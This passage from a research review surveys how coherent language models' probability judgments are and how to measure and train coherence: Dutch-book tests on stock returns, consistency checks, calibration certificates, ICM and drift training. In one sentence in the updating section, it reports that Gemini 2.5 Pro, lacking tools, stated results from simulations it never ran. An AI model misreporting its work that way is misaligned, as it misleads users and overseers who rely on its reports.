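Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, proposed an early account of such a distortion. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They then combined the answers into sums that should be zero, for example

P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(rainy or cold)

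Sums of the models' stated probabilities came out near zero on average when they had as many plus terms as minus terms, but were too high when they had more plus terms. People make the same errors. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

One psychological model explains the pattern by assuming that people imagine a few cases and combine the result with a prior that favours the middle of the scale. If the underlying credence is θ, the average statement is

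(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where N is the number of imagined cases and β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, coherent credences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 in the three weather claims become statements of 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, and the sum is 0.1 instead of 0. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in a claim and its negation become 0.66 and 0.34, which still sum to 1. A contrast pair can't reveal this distortion, but a richer set of claims can. Zhu and Griffiths prefer this explanation for language models too, although a rival account based on noise fits their data about as well.

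### Bets on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar ran the largest test of this kind, with 15 models and 365,100 queries. In each prompt, they gave a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day. They divided returns by their standard deviation and sorted them into four bins with edges at −1, 0 and 1. The bins can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. Each question went to a separate session, so the model's other answers were not in its context.

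In one particularly incoherent case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. At these prices, a bettor can buy a bet on each narrow range that pays a third of a unit, for a total of 0.2611, and sell a bet on the wide range that pays the same amount, for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one narrow range and owes a third on the wide one. If it falls outside, no bet pays, so the bettor keeps 0.0111 either way.

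The mean guaranteed profit per unit staked, across 100 combinations of stock and date, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the largest correction that the forecasts need to be coherent, so on average at least one of Mistral's 14 forecasts had to change by about 20 percentage points. Rounding could account for a profit of only 0.00005.

Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Most of each score reflects how hard daily returns are to predict. A forecaster who always gave each bin a probability of 0.25 would score 0.214 on these 14 events whatever happened, slightly better than the least accurate model.

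The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. Coherence separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in guaranteed profit and only 32 in Brier score. But the correlation need not hold beyond these 15 models. A forecaster who always says 0.25, for example, would be the most coherent and among the least accurate.

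Questions that linked two stocks or two days produced more incoherence. Adding 16 joint events, such as both stocks landing in their top bins, raised the mean profit by 0.0024. Because adding events never lowers this measure, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size, which differed in whether four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events. When the four events did, coherent forecasts had to satisfy an extra equation, which raised the profit by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 for two days.

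### Separate sessions and shared context

For GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added notes in which the person requesting the forecast mentioned, for example, that they had had coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. Notes that expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% had the largest effects. If a note pulls every answer towards 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its complement will sum to more than 1.

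Relevant information had mixed effects on the forecasts' coherence. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each bin improved it, while naming the company or adding a headline reduced it. Chance had little effect on the answers, since 95% of them were identical in all five repetitions.

Asking all 14 questions in a single prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar contrast with questions about future events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked them in one dialogue, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

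Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but keep no record from one chat to the next. Coherence within a chat is therefore weak evidence of coherent inner credences. A model that has just written 0.7 for a claim can get 0.3 for its negation by subtraction. Agreement between separate chats is more informative, because the model can't copy or adjust an earlier answer.

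### Updating on evidence

Probability theory also constrains how credences should change. Bayes' rule multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and an experimental result has probability 0.8 under the first and 0.2 under the second. The credence in the first rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second result of the same kind raises it to 0.94.

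Filbry and colleagues tested this with invented classes of protein. The prompt stated the initial probabilities and described how each class would behave in experiments, so the correct credences could be calculated. Without reasoning, all five models' credences drifted far from the correct values within a few experiments. The newer models often identified the most probable class but misjudged how decisive to be, giving it too much or too little probability. With reasoning on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact values.

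A harder version had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without tools it either made approximations that were too coarse or reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct credences. These results show that models can calculate coherent credences when they are given all the numbers, but most forecasts require them to supply the numbers themselves.

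### Whether incoherence predicts error

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, examined whether incoherence can stand in for error when the outcomes are still unknown. They applied ten checks to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Their measure is again a guaranteed profit, but in a market with logarithmic prices. For credences q in a claim and q′ in its negation, it is

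−2 ln(√(q(1 − q′)) + √((1 − q)q′))

This is also what Hess and Levine's measure gives with binary KL divergence, so conflicts between confident answers count for more.

The table shows how strongly incoherence on each check correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means less coherent forecasters were less accurate. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles.

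| Check | Requirement | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equal credences for two wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(A if B)P(B) + P(A if not B)P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
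| Disjunction | P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was informative on both sets of questions. The negation check, which uses the same rule as CCS, had a correlation with the wrong sign on news questions. General ability explains part of the overall correlation, since better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks. A second measure of incoherence, based on a statistical test, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

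Making a forecaster more coherent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer a question and some related ones, then replaced its answer to the first question with the nearest coherent value. This reduced incoherence on the checks used for the repair, but it didn't reliably improve results on other checks or the Brier score. This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which guarantees a better total score over all the related questions, but not necessarily a better score on each one.

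Incoherence may be more useful for finding the questions that a given model gets wrong. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on the law of total probability, the fifth check in the table. Suppose a model gives a report a 0.60 chance of being true. Asked separately, it gives a 0.7 chance that the source is careful, a 0.8 chance that the report is true if the source is careful, and a 0.3 chance that the report is true if the source is careless. These answers imply a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, which is 0.05 higher than the direct answer.

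GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Within every model, questions with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that part of this relation is automatic, because if the direct and implied answers differ, at least one must be wrong. The gap is still a practical warning sign because one can compute it before knowing the truth.

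Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from persistent conflicts. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini's stayed away from zero and would remain after averaging. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence.

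### Different readouts of the same model

A model's incoherence can depend heavily on how researchers obtain its probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers a typed question with a probability instead of text. The study compared Jev with two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B: the probability of "yes" as the first token, and the probability the model stated when asked. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, and exactly one applied. For each label, the researchers asked both whether it applied and whether it did not.

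| Readout | Average gap between the sum and 1 | Average sum | Both accepted, of 480 pairs | Both rejected, of 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |

The two readouts of Qwen erred in opposite directions on the same questions. So at least part of the incoherence must come from the readout, and neither set of numbers can simply be the model's credences.

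Jev was the most coherent of the three, but its average gap was about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Its gap was 0.142 for probabilities near the middle and 0.018 for those near 0 or 1, which fits Hess and Levine's suggestion that decisive credences are easier to keep coherent. Qwen's first-token readout didn't follow this pattern, with gaps of 0.296 near the middle and 0.272 near the ends.

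### Proving miscalibration without answers

Jev gave an average probability of 0.380 to statements that a particular label applied. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so exactly a third of these statements are true. Li and colleagues could therefore tell that Jev's average was too high without looking at the correct answers.

*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) generalises this reasoning. If the answers to a question are calibrated, their average equals the frequency of the event. Frequencies are always coherent, so calibrated answers to related questions must have coherent averages. Suppose a model's answers average 0.8 for "A?" and 0.8 for "not A?". The two frequencies must sum to 1, so the averages are wrong by at least 0.6 in total, or a mean of 0.3 per question. Kato calls such a lower bound a certificate. A certificate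 doesn't show which average is wrong, because 0.8 could be exactly right for either question.

A model's answers can be calibrated on each question separately and still conflict every time, as with the two wordings of the question about rain. For example, if A is true half the time, a model that always gives A a probability of 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, but always gives "not A" 0.5, is calibrated on both questions. Yet its two probabilities never add up to 1. The amount of incoherence can therefore overstate the miscalibration. Kato gives another example of this, in which the four cases in the table are equally common.

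| Answer for A | Answer for not A | Truth of A that minimises the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | False |
| 1 | 0.5 | True |
| 0 | 0.75 | False |
| 1 | 0.25 | True |

The averages of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent. If A is true in the second and fourth cases only, the answers for A are perfect, and 0.5 is right for "not A" in the first two cases. But the answers for "not A" are off by 0.25 in the third case, where it is true and gets 0.75, and in the fourth, where it is false and gets 0.25. The miscalibration therefore averages 0.125 for this question and 0.0625 over both questions. Kato proves that it can't be smaller, whatever the truth. Coherence requires an average change of 0.1875 per answer, three times the provable miscalibration.

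A tiny change in the stated probabilities can change the exact bound a lot. If the model that always gives "not A" 0.5 instead gave it 0.499 when A is false and 0.501 when A is true, the provable error would jump from 0 to about 0.25, because the two values now differ according to whether A is true, and both are far from the truth. Kato therefore also derives a smaller, stable bound by using a bettor whose stakes may change only gradually with the price.

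Kato computed certificates for four systems, including Jev, that sorted news articles and encyclopedia entries by topic. All seven certificates were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194, and they were about half to nine tenths of the calibration error that Kato estimated with labels. A certificate of zero would have shown only that the method had not detected miscalibration, since a model can be perfectly coherent and still badly calibrated.

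### One belief inferred from many answers

All these tests compare the stated numbers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats each answer as a noisy sign of one underlying belief and tests how well that belief predicts the model's other answers. It covers three kinds of question: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher result.

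For each case, the researchers collected 16 answers. One was a numerical probability, two were choices among ranges or verbal ratings, and 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. They assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1 lay behind all the answers, and that the log-odds of choosing an action were

α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))

with a separate α and a positive β for each decision. A higher belief then always makes the action more likely. The researchers inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

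For the most capable models, the inferred belief ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone retained over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers, but it retained much less for weak models.

Some of the decisions were equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. A model might be told to screen at a probability of at least one third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet on the disease wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

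These results support the idea that capable models act on something like a single credence. But the method uses the stated probability to set the scale of z. If a model systematically exaggerated its probabilities, the inferred belief would be exaggerated too, and each decision's α and β could compensate. The 90% figure therefore shows that stated probabilities contain most of the information relevant to a model's decisions, but not that they match the model's credences.

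The study also suggests that some credences form during reasoning. The researchers had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several lines of reasoning about the same case and then sampled several probabilities after each. About half of the variation in probabilities within a case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. A model may therefore state conflicting probabilities in two sessions because it reached different credences, even if it is coherent within each session.

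### Indecision, dogmatism and hidden credences

Like other tests of coherence, these do not penalise indecision or dogmatism. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules for negation, paraphrase and total probability. Someone who is certain every day that the return will fall between 0 and 1 is coherent on all 14 stock events, but has a Brier score of 0.57 on days when it falls outside that range.

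The tests also can't detect a consistent difference between the probabilities a model states and those its activations encode. Suppose a probe correctly reads a credence of 0.9 in a claim, but the model always states 0.4 for the claim and 0.6 for its negation. These statements are coherent, and if the model's decisions also match them, the method of *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* will infer a belief of about 0.4.

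## Experiments that train models to be more coherent

Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, but researchers can also train the model itself so that the credences it expresses agree with one another. If incoherence then falls, the training has worked, but the result is not evidence about what the model believed beforehand. Training the model has the same degenerate solutions as training a probe, namely credences of 0.5 everywhere and unfounded certainty.

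### A penalty for guaranteed betting losses

Andrews proposes penalising a model during training by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. A researcher would write groups of events with known logical relations, ask the model for the probability of each event, and use linear programming to find the best Dutch book, which is the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit. Nobody needs to know which events occur, so a computer can generate as many groups as needed. The penalty changes continuously with the model's probabilities and is zero only when they are coherent. A second model could search for questions on which the first is most incoherent. Each group could also include several wordings of a question, so that the penalty increases when the model gives them different probabilities.

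Andrews ran no experiments but cites earlier evidence that training can improve coherence. In 2023 Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson took language models trained on synthetic text and made them more coherent through self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. In September 2026 Dragonevskiy trained chat models against a bettor, which Betz and Richardson had not used.

### Why next-token training allows conflicts between contexts

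Dragonevskiy bases the argument for a new training objective on an example of two authors who disagree about a claim and tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts their text perfectly gives the claim a different credence in each style, and the next-token loss includes no term that compares these credences.

The size of the conflict depends on how well the style identifies the author. If it does so with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two credences differ by ρ, which ranges from 0 (the style is uninformative) to 1 (the style always identifies the author). In the original example, each author uses their usual style 80% of the time, so ρ is 0.6.

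Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about the author, and requires credences to match only across formats that the model's deployers consider equivalent in meaning. A predictor that imitates text faithfully cannot also give the same answer in every format.

The requirement therefore depends on what the model is for, because a simulator of many authors should vary its credences with style, while an assistant should not. The theorem also concerns a perfect predictor of text, but chat models have had further training, so the size of the gap in practice has to be measured.

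Dragonevskiy also proves a result about chains of inference, which gives a reason to want incoherence to be small at every step. Let q₀ be the credence in the starting claim and qₙ the credence in the conclusion after n steps. Each step uses at most m further premises, each with a credence of at least 1 − ε, and may violate the rules of probability by at most δ. Then

1 − qₙ ≤ (1 − q₀) + n(mε + δ)

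For example, if an argument starts from a claim with a credence of 0.95 and takes five coherent steps, each adding one premise at 0.98, the conclusion gets a credence of at least 0.85. If each step can be off by 0.03, this lower limit drops to 0.70. Dragonevskiy adds that overconfidence in the conclusion would also allow a Dutch book, but this requires an upper limit on the credence. An inference sets only a lower limit, because its conclusion can be true even when a premise is false.

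### Incoherence before training

Dragonevskiy first measured incoherence in four chat models, using 600 groups of related claims about real and invented things. A model's credence was the probability of an affirmative first token, divided by the total probability of all valid answers. Each question appeared in three formats, two in Russian and one in English. The median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model, which met the condition set in advance for ending the project.

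A minority of cases had large conflicts that the median did not show. The table separates these cases and omits one Russian format whose answers were unreliable. With a total stake of one unit, the profit on a pair of claims cannot exceed 0.5.

| Model | Median profit, all patterns | Median profit on negation, Russian / English | Mean profit between the two languages | Share of claims with a profit above 0.25 between languages |
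|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 / 0.165 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 / 0.001 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 / 0.105 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 / 0.117 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

Conflicts between languages fit the argument about next-token training, although Dragonevskiy looked for them only after the planned test had failed. The conflicts did not shrink steadily as models got larger. The 7B model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages, but its median profit was 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. Both values are close to the maximum, so the model must often have given nearly certain answers that contradicted each other.

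The low medians of the larger Qwen models are also less impressive than they look, because the apparent improvement in coherence with size is partly growing overconfidence. The 7B model's decisiveness, measured by normalised entropy on a scale where 1 means certainty, was close to 1 almost everywhere, even though some of the questions were about invented things, for which a probability of 0.5 is appropriate. The 1.5B model scored between 0.3 and 0.7. SmolLM3 was more sensible, and was much more decisive about real things than about invented ones.

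Some apparent incoherence came from errors in reading the answers. In one early run, the Cyrillic letter for one answer option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the results. Dragonevskiy noticed such errors because the credences in different formats conflicted.

### Training against a bettor

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the loss

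task loss + λ × guaranteed profit

The task loss rewards correct yes-or-no answers to factual questions. The bettor may combine only two credences at a time. Giving credence q to a claim and q′ to its negation adds |q + q′ − 1|/2 to the penalty. Giving credences q₁ and q₂ to the same claim in two formats adds |q₁ − q₂|/2. For example, a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation adds 0.1, and a credence of 0.7 in a claim in English and 0.4 in the same claim in Russian adds 0.15.

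With λ = 1, the median profit on negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed. Their accuracy on questions that require combining several comparisons dropped to chance. Dragonevskiy found that collapsed models either gave every claim a credence of 0.5 or gave extreme credences that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. The task loss did not prevent this, probably because it did not score the claims used in the bets.

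The second experiment added such a score, the Brier term μ(q − t)², where t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The term applied to the real-world claims in the bets but not to the invented ones. The table compares both experiments with control runs trained on the task loss alone.

| Measure | Untrained | Experiment 1, control | Experiment 1, betting penalty | Experiment 2, control | Experiment 2, betting penalty and Brier term |
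|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negation | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 86% | 79% | 83% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 72–73% | 95% | 70% | 94% | 91% |

With the Brier term, the model became more coherent with no measurable loss of accuracy, since the 3-point drop on chained comparisons is well within the variation between runs. This agrees with the mathematical result that a penalty for incoherence and a proper score don't conflict at the optimum. Eight of the ten runs met the standard for stability.

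In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also lowered λ to 0.3 and kept the version of the model from each run that did best on separate validation questions. The lower λ can't explain the improvement by itself, because four runs with λ = 1 and the Brier term also did well. But keeping the best version may have helped to avoid collapse.

Training on correct answers alone made the model less coherent. The profit on negation rose in both control groups, as did the profit on transitivity, the rule that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C. The transitivity profit rose from 0.0036 to 0.020. With the betting penalty and Brier term, it fell to 0.0015, even though the bettor never used groups of three claims. A proper score favours coherent credences at its optimum, but a short round of fine-tuning on separate facts evidently doesn't bring a model to that optimum.

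### What the bettor contributes

To separate the effects of the Brier term and the bettor, Dragonevskiy trained another set of models with the task loss and the Brier term but no bettor. Their median profit on negation was 0.118, compared with 0.282 for the control and 0.0015 with the bettor. The Brier term accounts for some of the improvement on negation because its targets for a claim and its negation always sum to 1. It did not help between formats, where the mean profit was 0.137 without the bettor and 0.041 with it. The bettor therefore accounts for the whole improvement between formats, where the argument about next-token training predicts conflicts.

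An alternative that needs no training is to project the model's credences onto the coherent set. On claims about real things, this raised accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2% but lowered it on pairs of formats from 50.0% to 46.8%. The theorem of Predd and colleagues guarantees a better total Brier score, not more correct yes-or-no answers. For example, if a true claim gets 0.6 in one format and 0.3 in another, projection replaces both with 0.45, which improves the total Brier score from 0.65 to 0.605 but turns one correct answer into a wrong one.

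The bettor in these experiments is given the information about which claims are related. Ordinary text doesn't include that information, so Dragonevskiy also trained a small neural network to find profitable bets. The network divided its stake among four groups of related claims and four decoys, such as a claim and the negation of an unrelated one. It learned to put about 75% of its stake on the related groups. The model trained against it became as coherent as with the exact bettor, but was less accurate on chained comparisons, at 73.5%.

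### Other models and the failures at 7B

The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a 3.8B model from another developer. Over six runs, the median profit on negation fell from 0.086 to almost zero, and accuracy on facts was 82%, compared with 78% for the control. The mean profit fell less, from 0.221 to 0.076, which implies that some claims still had large conflicts. The median profit was also lower for a Russian phrase for negation that the model had not seen in training, at 0.005 compared with 0.126 for the control.

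The same settings worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B. The profit on negation fell from 0.118 to zero, and the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But accuracy on facts collapsed to 51% in one of the four runs, and another run narrowly missed the standard for stability. Four later runs avoided collapse, two with a weaker betting penalty and two with a stronger Brier term, but two runs per setting are too few to show that either setting is reliable.

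All these results come from short questions built from templates, and the model's credence is always the probability of its first token. A model might learn to make these outputs agree without changing how it represents the claims internally. Making a model more coherent also does not give it facts it lacks, so the training does not address factual hallucinations.

### Labels that predict one another

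Dragonevskiy's method needs the correct answers for some claims. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a way to train a model without any. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model, one that has learned only to predict text, and a set of unlabelled statements. It searches for the true-or-false labels that maximise

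α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To compute mutual predictability, the researchers take each statement in turn, prompt the model with all the other labelled statements, and record the log probability that the model assigns to the statement's label. They then sum these log probabilities. The score is high if the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises. A contradiction is a violation of a simple rule, such as the rule that two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be correct.

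Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Labelling them false, true, false, true avoids contradiction, and so does the opposite labelling. Because the model has learned what "harmless" means, the first labelling is more predictable to it. CCS has no similar way to determine which end of its scale means "true".

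Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually. It begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions by relabelling the statements involved. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck with a poor labelling, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

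The separate repair step is necessary because the score penalises contradictions only weakly. With the usual α of 50, raising one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.94 adds more to the score than removing a contradiction does.

The degenerate solution is to give every statement the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. When statements come in opposite pairs, as in the example, requiring the two labels to differ prevents this. The rule that two different answers can't both be true is weaker, because the search can still label every answer false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the search rarely collapsed even without a rule. On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, it almost always collapsed unless the researchers enforced the rule.

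Wen and colleagues conclude that the method succeeds mainly because of mutual predictability and that the logical rules mostly prevent collapse. Coherence also played a limited role in Schouten and Bloem's experiments with CCS, where most of the accuracy came from the other term in the loss.

### Results and limits of the method

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the labels that ICM produced. The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent. The first column gives the accuracy of the same models when trained instead on the benchmark's correct labels or, for Alpaca, on human judgments. The CCS figures come from a probe on the unchanged model, using the layer and orientation that gave the highest accuracy.

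| Task | Correct or human labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels. Label quality also depends on more than accuracy. When the researchers randomly corrupted correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's, the corrupted labels gave worse results. ICM's errors may be less harmful because they fit the model's understanding of the task.

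The method also worked on a much larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 comparisons between responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

ICM fails when the model would not think of the intended concept. In one test, the researchers secretly preferred whichever of two poems mentioned the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM's accuracy was no better than chance.

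Mutual predictability does not single out truth, although Wen and colleagues present it as a remedy for the problem that many features besides truth satisfy the rules of logic. The opinions of a consistent political partisan also predict one another, and so would labels based on whether "Banana" appears at the end of a text, once enough examples had revealed the pattern. The labelling that the search finds depends on what the model already associates with the wording of the task. This works well for "correct" and "harmless", but it does not guarantee accurate labels on questions where the model associates "true" with what people commonly say.

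ICM also labels every statement either true or false, so its labels are always decisive, and a claim about a fair coin gets the same kind of label as a claim about arithmetic. ICM therefore offers no evidence that a model can be both coherent and appropriately uncertain, and its accuracy figures do not measure calibration.

### A theory of joint predictability

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why such methods can improve accuracy. It uses "coherence" to mean the joint probability that a model assigns to a whole set of answers. This differs from the coherence of credences, because an improbable set of answers can still be free of contradiction.

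Their example concerns which sauces someone uses for burgers and fries. The model gives probability 0.3 to mayonnaise on both and 0.175 to each of four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. For burgers alone, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 0.35 to 0.3, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair. A method that considers all the answers together can therefore choose differently from one that takes the most likely answer to each question.

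The joint probability is the product of each answer's probability given the earlier answers. ICM's mutual predictability instead conditions each answer on all the others. The two scores are closely related but not identical, so the theory applies to ICM only approximately.

A set of answers with a high joint probability also has a short description. An efficient code needs about 1.7 bits for an outcome with probability 0.3 and 2.5 bits for one with probability 0.175. Statisticians have long preferred hypotheses with short descriptions as a form of regularisation, a restraint that keeps a method from fitting accidents of its training data. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind. Suppose that N questions have known answers and that describing a full set of answers takes B bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, its accuracy on the known questions differs from its accuracy on all questions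 by at most

√((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 32 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 100 bits and 15 points for one that takes 20 bits. Qiu and colleagues also show that the best worst-case guarantee comes from the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the true answers. In practice, they recommend a pretrained model.

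This result concerns only a lower limit on accuracy in unlucky cases, which is weaker than a proof that the method works. Qiu and colleagues stress that another form of regularisation could do better in typical cases. The formula also gives no guarantee when N is 0, which is the situation ICM is meant for. They conjecture that pretraining data can take the place of known answers.

Their own experiment shows that searching too hard for jointly predictable answers can lead to wrong ones. They had Llama-3.2-1B repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school mathematics problems, with some of its other answers in the prompt. In the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required the correct answers. Early versions sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers that predicted each other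 well but were often wrong. The researchers reduced this problem by generating half of the new answers from the original prompt.

### Credences that drift when a model repeats itself

Coherence also restricts how a model's credences can change as it reads its own answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked models to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, with each answer added to the context for the next. These answers give the model no new information about the world, so its credence after the next answer should, on average, equal its credence now.

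Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4. If it writes A, its credence in A rises to 0.8, and if it writes B, its credence in A falls to 0.3. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches its initial credence, as it should. If the credence fell only to 0.5 after B, the average would be 0.68, and the model's credence in A would tend to drift upwards for no reason. Probability theorists call a process without such drift a martingale.

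In Llama-3.1-8B, average credences drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues trained this model and OLMo-3-7B to avoid the drift. They let each model continue its sequence of answers, calculated its average probabilities at a later step, and trained it to give those probabilities at an earlier step. The loss treats the later probabilities as a fixed target, so training moves the early credences towards them. This training greatly reduced drift in both models, and adding a few separately sampled "seed answers" to the prompt reduced it further.

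They suggest that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief, which it fails to access at the start. The accuracy results make this doubtful. On common-sense questions, the untrained Llama model's settled answers without seed answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it was asked directly. The instruction to answer repeatedly may have distorted the credences.

With five seed answers, the trained Llama model was about as accurate as the original model when asked directly, and better calibrated on all three sets of questions. The calibration error on common-sense questions fell from 0.107 to 0.067. With only one seed answer, the calibration error on science questions rose from 0.125 to 0.194. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing drift does not guarantee calibration. The loss does not measure whether answers are true, and a model that always gave the options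 equal probability would have no drift.

### Actions that follow from credences

A model can hold coherent credences and still act against them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six small models to avoid this. In one of their cases, the model has to decide whether a student who may drop out should get academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support is the better choice if the probability of dropping out is at least

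100 / (100 + 1,000) = 0.091

The researchers first asked for the probability alone five times and averaged the answers. In a new session, they presented the same evidence with the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. This separates two errors. A model may change its credence because the stakes changed, or it may choose an action that does not follow from the credence it just stated. Before training, and without written reasoning, the models made the second error in a quarter to a half of their decisions.

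For training, Yamin and colleagues used each model's own average credence as the correct probability and the best action given that credence as the correct decision. They never used the actual outcomes. Because the targets are fixed before training starts, the model can't reduce its loss by moving every credence to 0.5 or to certainty. But training preserves any errors in the original credences.

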